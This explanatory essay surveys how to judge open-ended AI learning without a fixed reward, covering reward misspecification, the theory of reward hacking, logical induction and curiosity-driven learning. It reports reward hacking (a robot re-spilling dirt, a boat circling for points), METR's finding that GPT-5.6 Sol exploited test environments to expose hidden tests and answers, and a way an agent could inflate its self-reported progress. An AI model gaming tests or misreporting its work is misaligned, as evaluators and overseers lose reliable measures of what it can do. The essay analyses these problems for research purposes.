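# Judging whether an open-ended AI system learns well without a fixed reward

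## What it means to learn well, and the trouble with a fixed reward

Open-ended learning keeps producing new skills, goals or artifacts and has no final task. Designers usually train an artificial intelligence system by picking a task, defining a score for it, and running an algorithm that changes the system until the score goes up. Anyone can then use the score to judge whether the system has learned well. This doesn't work for an open-ended system. It will meet or invent problems that nobody foresaw, so nobody will have chosen a score for them.

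Calling a change "learning" assumes some view of what counts as better or worse. A robot's gearbox wears down with use, so the robot changes with experience, but hardly anyone would say the gearbox has learned something. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) distinguishes learning from wear using an objective function, a rule that scores performance. Learning improves the score, at least on average or in the long run, and wear does not. This definition works only after someone has chosen the measure, since wear would count as learning if looser gears scored higher. When the tasks are not known in advance, it is unclear where that measure should come from.

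A rule for deciding whether one course of learning is better than another is a learning criterion. The standard candidate in AI is reward.

### The vocabulary of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and arrives in a new one. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and training pushes the agent to make the total as high as it can.

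Future reward usually counts for less than present reward. The common target is a discounted sum, in which a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, with γ (gamma) somewhere below 1. The value of a state is the sum an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. The agent does not know this number, so it keeps a value estimate, which is its current prediction of the total future reward from that state. A classical method called temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate by means of a prediction error:

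prediction error = reward received + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the present state)

When the error is positive, things are going better than the agent predicted, and the estimate rises.

Reward and value estimates are easy to confuse, but they can differ. The post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked. Taking the drug would deliver plenty of reward, but the person refuses because their estimate of where it leads is low.

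A utility function ranks whole outcomes or histories by number, whereas a reward function scores them step by step. Theorists describe an agent with a utility function as maximising its expected utility. Loss is the counterpart of reward in the kinds of machine learning that work from examples. It measures how wrong an output is, and training reduces it. Regret is the gap between the reward a learner received and the reward the best available policy would have received. It is measured in the same units as the reward, so any flaw in the reward also affects regret, even though regret sounds more like a judgement of the learning itself than the other terms do.

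### A cleaning robot that earns more by cleaning less

Suppose that an office produces 10 units of fresh dirt an hour and that a robot earns one point for each unit it collects. At first the robot bumps into desks and earns 2 points an hour. With practice it gets to the dirt quickly enough to collect all 10 units. Then it starts tipping its bag out on the carpet and collecting the same dirt again, which earns it 40 points an hour. These numbers are made up, but Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum cleaner that uses the same trick to maximise the dirt it cleans up.

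The robot's learning curve, which plots its score against training time, climbs from 2 to 10 to 40. The carpet gets cleaner as the score rises from 2 to 10, then dirtier as it rises from 10 to 40.

The learning algorithm is working correctly. With one-hour steps and a γ of 0.9, a steady 10 points an hour is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and a well-trained honest robot will have an estimate close to that. In its first hour of tipping it receives 40 points, so the prediction error is 40 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 30. The estimate then rises until it reaches 400, where the error is 40 + 0.9 × 400 − 400 = 0 and the robot predicts its own rewards perfectly. If tipping gives the most reward of any available policy, the switch also cuts the robot's regret from 30 points an hour to zero.

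This is reward misspecification, where behaviour that the designers did not want can raise the reward. DeepMind (2020) recounts a real case in which an agent steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. To help it finish the race quickly, the designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks on the track, but the agent went in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

The obvious fix is to reward the result instead of the activity. Russell and Norvig suggest one point for each clean square of floor at each time step, and under that rule tipping dirt back onto the floor loses points. But a real robot has only its sensors to go by, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Even with a perfect view of the floor, a robot that does a mediocre job all day can get the same average cleanliness as one that cleans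 furiously and takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig leave it to the reader to decide which is better.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines how far repairs of this kind can go in the general case of a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer really wants. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is not hackable, since no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy score while lowering the owner's. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point to the owner) above cleaning the other two rooms (2 points).

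The house is a lucky case because the robot has only eight policies, one for each choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may choose actions at random, and all such policies are allowed, a proxy and a true reward are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and two linear functions that slope in different directions will rank some pair of points in opposite orders.

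Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever find it. They also proved that for any finite list of policies, some safe, non-trivial pair of rewards exists. This is somewhat reassuring if a designer can write the list, but much less so for an open-ended learner, which is interesting because it comes up with policies nobody listed.

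### The same trouble in a test score

Scores used only to measure a system, not to train it, have the same weakness. On 26 June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

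The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. By cheating METR means raising the score through bugs in the test environment or through strategies that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions so as to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

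| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three ways of scoring cheating attempts have problems. The standard rule counts them as failures, which hides the possibility that the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it never showed. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

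The choice of rule affects how the model compares with others. Transformer notes that under the standard rule, the model comes out about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic. An estimate more than twenty times as large would presumably change that order. The time horizon could not settle the matter alone, because someone first had to decide what counted as doing the task. METR did conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

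### Which goals a reward can express

A designer who picks the wrong reward can hope to find a better one, but there may not always be a right one. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that there is. His reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the idea for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They found goals that no Markov reward captures. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. The simplest example has two states and two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each state.

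Suppose the cleaning robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom, wiping each with a red or a blue cloth. For hygiene, the owner wants a different cloth in each room but does not care which goes where. The rooms are the states and the cloths are the actions, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each cloth in each room. The two acceptable policies, red-then-blue and blue-then-red, together use each number once. So do the two unacceptable policies, red-then-red and blue-then-blue. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second room does not change this, since it shrinks the bathroom numbers equally in both totals.

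Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward that fitted them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then gave the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, including gambles over histories, and begin with the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down for rational preference:

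- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that meets all four has a utility function. For a Markov reward it must meet a fifth, temporal indifference. Putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink the gap between them, by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that step, but may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference meets the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount reproduce it, through the formula

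utility of (step, then history) = reward for the step + discount for the step × utility of the history.

The two cloths break the fifth axiom. Blue is better in the bathroom if the kitchen has red, and red is better if the kitchen has blue, so the first step reverses the order of preference. Other goals violate earlier axioms. For example, someone who wants to maximize one quantity while keeping the expected total of a second above some floor can violate independence and continuity, and then no utility function can represent their preferences.

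These results do less damage to reward than the word "inexpressible" suggests. The cloth problem disappears if the robot remembers which cloth it used last and the reward may depend on the memory. More generally, any preference that meets the first four axioms has a reward that fits it: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The price is that the reward may depend on the entire past, which a limited agent may be unable to store. (Gershman argues along similar lines that even an agent which picks its own goals fits the ordinary framework, given a large enough state.)

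For open-ended learning, the more serious limit is that both sets of proofs assume somebody already has the goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learner, Bob. They supply an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a finite environment that Alice knows in full. They also proved that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice has to know which environments Bob will face. The proofs by Bowling and colleagues require a preference that ranks every pair of possible histories, which for an open-ended learner would include histories full of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. If the reward is inferred from people's behaviour, Alice doesn't have to write it down, but people cannot reveal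 a preference they have not formed.

### Four questions for any learning criterion

Any proposal to judge learning without a fixed reward must still hold something else fixed, such as a set of tasks, an observer, a test or a rule of inference. If the criterion shifted with every change in the learner, any change would count as learning, even wear in a gearbox. The fixed element may be less direct than a reward and harder to notice.

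It also matters whether a learner can meet the standard without learning anything worthwhile. The tipping robot shows that this can happen with a fixed reward. Letting the learner grade itself does not solve the problem. Russell and Norvig warn that an agent could then achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that its performance was perfect.

A fixed reward is a good standard for comparing two learners on the same task, and a rival standard will struggle to match it. If two robots work on the same floor under the same rule, it is clear which scored more. The advantage fades once the robots have different tasks. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the preference determines the reward only up to a positive scale factor, so multiplying every reward by a hundred leaves the goal unchanged. Points from one task therefore can't be converted into points from another, and an open-ended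 learner is always moving between tasks.

The last question is whether anyone can correct the standard itself, and on what evidence. Nothing in the robot's training counts against tipping out the bag, because the score is up, the predictions are accurate and the regret is zero. Somebody has to look at the carpet, decide that the scoring is wrong and write a new rule, relying on an idea of a clean office that was never in the reward.

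## Logical induction: a standard for beliefs that needs no goal

A belief about whether the office floor is clean can be wrong regardless of anyone's goals, so beliefs are a natural place to look for a learning criterion that needs no reward. Probability theory already offers one. It requires a reasoner to keep its probabilities consistent with each other and to revise them by Bayes' theorem after each observation. But it doesn't work well for things a reasoner learns just by thinking.

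*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a problem for probability theory with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then in the logician's sense it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under probability theory, a consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence, so they face logical uncertainty, which is doubt about the consequences of what they already know. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to define what handling that doubt well would mean.

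### Beliefs as prices

The set-up has a slow source of proofs, called a deductive process, which is like a community of mathematicians adding a few machine-checked theorems to a database each day. Every day, a reasoner posts prices for sentences in a formal language and has to buy and sell shares in them at those prices. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%.

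A trader is a betting strategy that places orders on day *n* based on all prices so far, including that day's. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those whose running time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

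This definition applies even to questions that no proof will settle. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process produces "A or B", at least one must be true, so the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase forever.

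### A mispriced digit

Suppose the market keeps pricing claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30, for digits so far out that nobody has a shortcut to them, and that one claim in ten is true. A trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process has worked out the digit, then sells a share in a later claim. Ten typical sales bring in $3.00, and the trader pays out $1.00 on the one claim that turns out true, for a gain of $2.00, or $0.20 a share.

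No single sale can lose more than $0.70, and since the proportion of sevens settles at one in ten, a run of bad luck can only last so long. The losses have a floor and the gains have no ceiling, so the market fails the criterion. (The waiting matters. A trader who sold a share every day regardless would pile up unresolved claims, and until the proofs arrived nothing would rule out that all of them were true.)

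Cutting the price to $0.20 would still let the seller make $0.10 a share on average, and at $0.05 a buyer would make $0.05 a share. To prevent both profits, prices must approach $0.10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general result: if no method available to the traders can pick out a group of claims that is true more often than the rest, the price of each new claim must approach the overall frequency of truth. The 10% figure is right only for reasoners who can't predict the digits any better. If there were a quick way to predict which far digits are sevens, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to move towards $0 and $1. Even without one, each price ends up at $0 or $1 once the claim is proved or disproved.

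### Setting prices that nobody can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build a program that meets this demand for any deductive process, even though the traders see the prices before they bet. The program simulates the traders and picks prices that keep them from profiting.

The simplest case has one trader. A routine called MarketMaker reads the trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which that strategy earns almost nothing. One way to adjust prices is to raise a sentence's price whenever the trader would buy at that price and lower it whenever the trader would sell. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money. MarketMaker finds only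 an approximation to those prices, so the trader may gain a little, but never more than 2^−n dollars on day *n*. The trader's total gain over all days is less than a dollar.

Continuity also resolves the paradox posed by a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. If it instead moves smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, it must order nothing at some price, and MarketMaker can set that price.

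Two more routines extend this to all the traders at once. Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that its losses can't exceed a set amount. TradingFirm combines the budgeted traders into one, adding more of them each day, so that if any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. MarketMaker sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, so no single trader can exploit them either.

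### What the criterion guarantees

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by supposing that the prices have a flaw that never goes away, then describing a trader who would profit from it.

The price of every sentence must converge, for example. If one kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents a share on every swing. Prices must also become consistent with the logical relations between sentences. If exactly one of three sentences is true and they trade at 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will later have to pay out exactly $1.

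The market can similarly learn a pattern before anyone can prove it. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but may take a very long time. A trader can buy the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" for some input whenever it costs less than 95 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect the dollar and start again. To stop this, the market must from some day onward price the *n*th such claim near $1 by day *n*, even if the proof will not arrive until day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

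Calibration is the property closest to an ordinary test score. Among claims priced near 80 cents, about 80% should be true, provided the frequency of truth settles. Calibration alone is easy to cheat. A forecaster could take 50 claims it knows to be true and 50 claims of which 60% are true, announce 80% for all hundred, and be perfectly calibrated while hiding most of what it knows. This trick fails against traders, because anyone who can tell the two groups apart can make an average of 20 cents a share by buying the first group and selling the second.

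A good reasoner can also have a terrible track record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the claims in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of pi. The right probability for each claim is 50%. But after a block of a billion true claims, the reasoner will have assigned 50% to more than a billion claims, nearly all of them true. A judge who saw only the track record would mark the reasoner down.

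Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and found that ten more followed. This is decent evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning and isn't just a rule that suits one algorithm. The algorithm definitely lacks three of the remaining five, and two of those, efficiency and the ability to identify which questions matter for a decision, are serious gaps for a standard of learning.

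### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A logical inductor can change its probabilities just because it has computed for another day, even when no observation explains the change. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued that a rational person may also change their probabilities without such an observation, though he wasn't thinking about unproved theorems. He called his view radical probabilism.

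In a standard Bayesian update, a person becomes certain of what they have observed and adjusts everything else to fit. Jeffrey doubted that people are ever certain of an observation. Someone who glimpses a coat in a dim hallway might end up 80% confident that it is red, with no further fact they are sure of that accounts for the 80%. His first step was a rule for such cases:

new probability of B = c × (probability of B given A) + (1 − c) × (probability of B given not-A)

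where *c* is the new confidence in A. If a red coat is 90% likely to be Anna's and any other coat 20% likely, the glimpse makes it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% likely that Anna is home. When *c* is 1 the rule reduces to the Bayesian one.

Jeffrey's rule is still rigid because it leaves the 90% and the 20% unchanged. Jeffrey thought a rational person could revise those as well. Yablo (2026) supports this in *Fine-Grained Evidence* by arguing that when we learn that something is true, we may also change our view of how it came to be true. Suppose you learn that Anna or Ben left the light on, and the way you learn it makes Ben the likelier culprit. Conditioning on "Anna or Ben left it on" would keep the old odds between them. Yablo's generalisation of Bayes, called active conditioning, allows one learning event to raise the probability of the claim and also shift those odds.

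The traditional objection is that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who has connected Jeffrey's view with logical induction, replies that this argument works only if the bookie knows in advance how the person will revise their beliefs. The bookie can't learn this from people who can't foresee where their own thinking will lead. Almost any single change of mind is then allowed, apart from raising a probability that was zero, but a whole series of changes can still be ruled out if a bookie could exploit it.

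Demski gives an example in which a Bayesian reasoner loses money to a bookie. The reasoner is sure that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% probability, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the reasoner returns to 50%, and the next flip moves the probability of the two-thirds hypothesis to 67% or 33%. A fair coin returns to equal counts infinitely often, so these swings never stop. The bookie can repeatedly buy a bet that pays $1 if the two-thirds hypothesis is true for 33 cents and sell it back for 67, never risking more than about 33 cents at a time.

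A Bayesian will answer that the reasoner was certain the coin wasn't fair and so has no reason to worry about this case, or that the prior should have included a fair coin. The second answer repairs this example, but somebody can then devise another sequence outside the new list of hypotheses. It is unclear which side would prevail in the end. Demski seems right that the real world is too big to be on any reasoner's list, so a standard that works only when the truth is on the list is a poor one for a learner that keeps meeting new things.

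To avoid being exploited, a reasoner must also avoid changes in belief that it can predict. If you are at 50% today and expect to be at 70% tomorrow, someone can profit by trading on the difference, and you would do better to move now. Logical inductors come to satisfy a version of this condition, so on average they expect no change from further thought.

None of this fully separates learning from mere change. Demski imagines a pill that scrambles a person's beliefs. He thinks a radical probabilist will trust the next result of their own careful reasoning, but not whatever they would believe after taking the pill. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't and that he was offering what he saw as the sensible interpretation of them. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against a broader form of this complaint, that if probabilities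 are subjective then no judgement can be better than another. Logical induction does supply one sense of "better", since some sequences of prices lose unlimited money and others don't. But this standard applies to the whole sequence, and a single scrambled day in the middle need not change whether the sequence meets it.

### What is still held fixed

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero. The criterion is a yes-or-no test on an infinite sequence, so any finite stretch of nonsense is compatible with it. Two learners that both pass are tied, even if one learns in a week what takes the other a million years, and nobody can watch either for long enough to know that it passes. This makes the criterion much worse for comparing learners than the dirt-collecting robot's points.

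The theory also doesn't help much with estimating the wait. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. MarketMaker searches through candidate prices by brute force and checks each one against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. Thirty sentences already allow more than a billion labellings. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)", which understates the problem.

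Allowing fewer traders makes the test easier. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that the polynomial time limit on traders is not crucial to the definition. With a stricter limit, the market has fewer patterns to learn and can run faster. But someone has to choose the limit, and that choice determines which mistakes count.

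The larger fixed element is proof. A price of 30% for a claim about the digits of pi can be wrong regardless of what anyone wants, and in this respect the criterion works without a goal. But prices are judged against the deductive process, which the designer supplies. If a universal claim is true but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor will never become certain of it, however many instances it checks. No computable method can offer that certainty along with the other properties Garrabrant and colleagues wanted.

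More recent work has run into the same limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers an infinite grid of black and white squares and the claim that some column is black all the way down. No finite inspection can confirm or refute this claim. A bet that pays out if, on day *t*, one of the first *t* columns is black for its first *t* squares can mislead. If column 1 is black for only its first 2 squares, column 2 for 4, column 3 for 6 and so on, the bet looks like a winner every day even though the claim is false. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a general tension between a language rich enough for science and probabilities that anyone can compute. Even their most natural weakening of the usual assumptions leaves the probabilities uncomputable. Logical induction can still be computed because it requires only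 each day's prices, which become fully coherent only in the limit.

Correcting the standard is harder still, because a deductive process can add sentences but never withdraw one. If a bug put a false theorem into the database, traders would profit from treating it as true, and prices would move accordingly. A logical inductor can correct nearly any of its own beliefs, but it has no way to reduce its trust in its source of proofs. This may be tolerable in mathematics, but Demski's work on values starts from a setting where no source of feedback deserves that much trust.

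The criterion also doesn't assess what the reasoner chooses to think about. It treats claims about far digits of pi and the safety of a bridge alike, as sentences to be assigned probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", but an open-ended learner has to make that choice constantly. Rewarding the learner for gaining information is one possible way to guide the choice, but this reintroduces a reward.

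Similarly, extending the theory from belief to action brings in rewards. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions logical induction in connection with programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other. Such a search either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor can assign a probability in between. But a program can't choose a move from a probability alone. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) offers a comparable standard for choices, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. The rewards are given as part of the decision problem.

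## Rewarding an agent for what it learns: curiosity and knowledge-seeking

Logical induction doesn't help a reasoner choose what to think about. One remedy is to reward the learner for learning. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own predictions or skills, whereas an extrinsic reward comes from a task. With an intrinsic reward, the designer only has to decide how to measure whether a robot has learned something, not what the robot should achieve.

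### From prediction error to its decrease

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed his first curious agents around 1990. They had a model that predicted the next observation and a controller that earned a reward whenever the model was wrong. Errors were meant to show where there was something to learn. The controller would steer the agent towards situations the model predicted badly. As the model improved, the reward would disappear and the agent would move on.

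This breaks down wherever the model can't improve. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvement in the predictions instead of the error. Researchers now call this quantity learning progress, and a simple version is

learning progress = average error over an earlier stretch − average error over a recent stretch.

Suppose a robot can look at static on a screen, play with a new toy or play with a toy it knows well, and that its prediction errors run from 0 to 1. With made-up numbers:

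| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static on a screen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New toy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Known toy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error watches the static forever, because it gets a reward of 0.9 each time it looks. If it is rewarded for reducing its error instead, it chooses the new toy and leaves it once the error stops falling.

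The subtraction measures learning only if the robot compares errors on the same kind of activity. If it kept a single running error for everything it did, turning from the static on the screen to the known toy would lower that error from 0.9 to 0.05. The robot would receive a reward of 0.85 without learning anything, and could get it again by looking back at the screen and then returning to the toy.

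Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, avoided this with an algorithm that tracks errors separately for different kinds of experience. The robot records each situation, what it did and what happened next. All these records start in one region. When a region has enough records, the algorithm splits it in two along one sensor or motor dimension, making the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own error history. To choose an action, the robot checks which region each candidate falls into and usually takes the one whose region has had the largest recent drop in prediction error. It sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it might never discover that a neglected region had become learnable.

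The researchers tested this on a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat, with objects it could bite or bat. The dog began with disorganised movements and eventually concentrated on biting and batting the objects suited to each action. Nobody programmed that order, but the researchers chose the dog's sensors and the movements it could make, which determined much of what it could learn.

Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010) restates learning progress in terms of compression. If a learner needs 1,000 bits to store its observations and then discovers a pattern that lets it store them in 700, its reward is the 300 bits saved. Static contains no pattern to discover, so the learner gets no reward for observing it.

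### Curiosity with no other reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including many video games. They rewarded the agents for prediction error rather than progress, and never showed them the score. Many of the agents still scored well.

This result may be due as much to the design of video games as to curiosity. Game designers tend to reward players for reaching new places, and losing a life usually sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent can already predict.

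The same researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could now produce unpredictable images at any time, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly. This is called the noisy-television problem, and it is an experimental example of the static in the table.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid the trap by tracking their progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let volunteers choose freely among learning activities of different difficulty, including one that was random and so impossible to learn. The models that best fitted their choices included learning progress. People also used their current success rate, mainly to avoid tasks that were too easy. Progress therefore seems to influence what people choose to practise, though the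 study doesn't show that they choose well.

### Learning progress in language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can face thousands of goals phrased in ordinary language, which makes its progress slow to measure. Estimating its success rates just once, with 20 attempts at each of 10,000 goals, would take 200,000 attempts, and many of the estimates would be out of date by the end. Experts can reduce the work by grouping similar goals by hand, but the groups may not suit goals added later.

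In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead trained the agent to predict its own competence and learning progress. The agent uses similarities in meaning between goals to apply what it learns about one goal to its estimates for others. For example, an agent that had just learned to grow carrots could predict that it would do better with tomatoes before trying them. In an interactive environment with a large set of goals that changed during training, this was the only method tested that let the agent master all of them. This is good evidence that learning progress is a useful way to order practice, although each goal still came with a test of success.

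Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reward progress on each task directly, on top of the ordinary reward for finishing it. After each attempt, the agent reviews what it did and estimates how much of the task it completed, from 0 to 1. It then earns

intrinsic reward = completion estimate − best past success rate, or zero if that is negative.

The "best past success rate" is the highest average success the agent has reached on that task in any earlier round of attempts. If it is 0.4, a failed attempt that got 70% of the way through the task earns a reward of 0.3, and one that got 30% of the way earns nothing. A shopping agent can thus earn a reward for finding the right item even if it fails to buy it.

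The agent also writes itself short lessons from its successes and failures, and retrieves those that look relevant and useful on similar tasks. With the progress reward and these lessons combined, a model of about 7 billion parameters beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, by 18.3% on household tasks, 15.4% on online shopping, 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9% on Minesweeper.

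A possible weakness is that the agent estimates its own completion, whereas the best past success rate comes from real outcomes. An agent that learned to report a completion of 1.0 after every failure would earn a reward of 0.6 each time, as long as its real success rate stayed at 0.4. In one version, Zhang, Liu and colleagues train the agent to judge its attempts accurately, but the accuracy reward depends only on whether the agent correctly called the attempt a success or a failure. An agent could earn that reward and still exaggerate how close it came to succeeding.

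Agents can also learn from the consequences of their actions without any reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took states from expert demonstrations, had the agent try other actions there, and trained it to predict the results. On a travel website, for example, it might learn which error message follows an invalid date. Across eight environments, this beat training on the demonstrations alone. The agent gets no reward for surprise, so it has no reason to seek out a noisy television. But the method still relies on experts to show which states matter and which actions to copy.

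### An agent that seeks only information

In theory, an ideal curious agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its environment works, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem, without measuring errors. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent of this type that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the idea to environments that involve chance.

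The 2013 agent's utility is information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, defines it through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For hypotheses with probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p*, and

information gain = entropy before the observation − entropy after it.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a switch controlling the red lamp or the green lamp. The entropy of its beliefs is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it flips the switch and sees which lamp comes on, one hypothesis has probability 1 and the entropy falls to zero. The test yields 0.69 nats of information, and repeating it yields none. A less reliable test, which points to the right lamp 90% of the time, yields 0.37 nats on average.

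If the robot instead watches a coin that it knows is fair, both hypotheses about the switch give heads a probability of 50%, so neither outcome changes the probability of either hypothesis and the gain is zero. The same is true of static whose statistics the robot already knows. More generally, an observation, however unpredictable, has an expected gain only if hypotheses that the robot takes seriously make different predictions about it.

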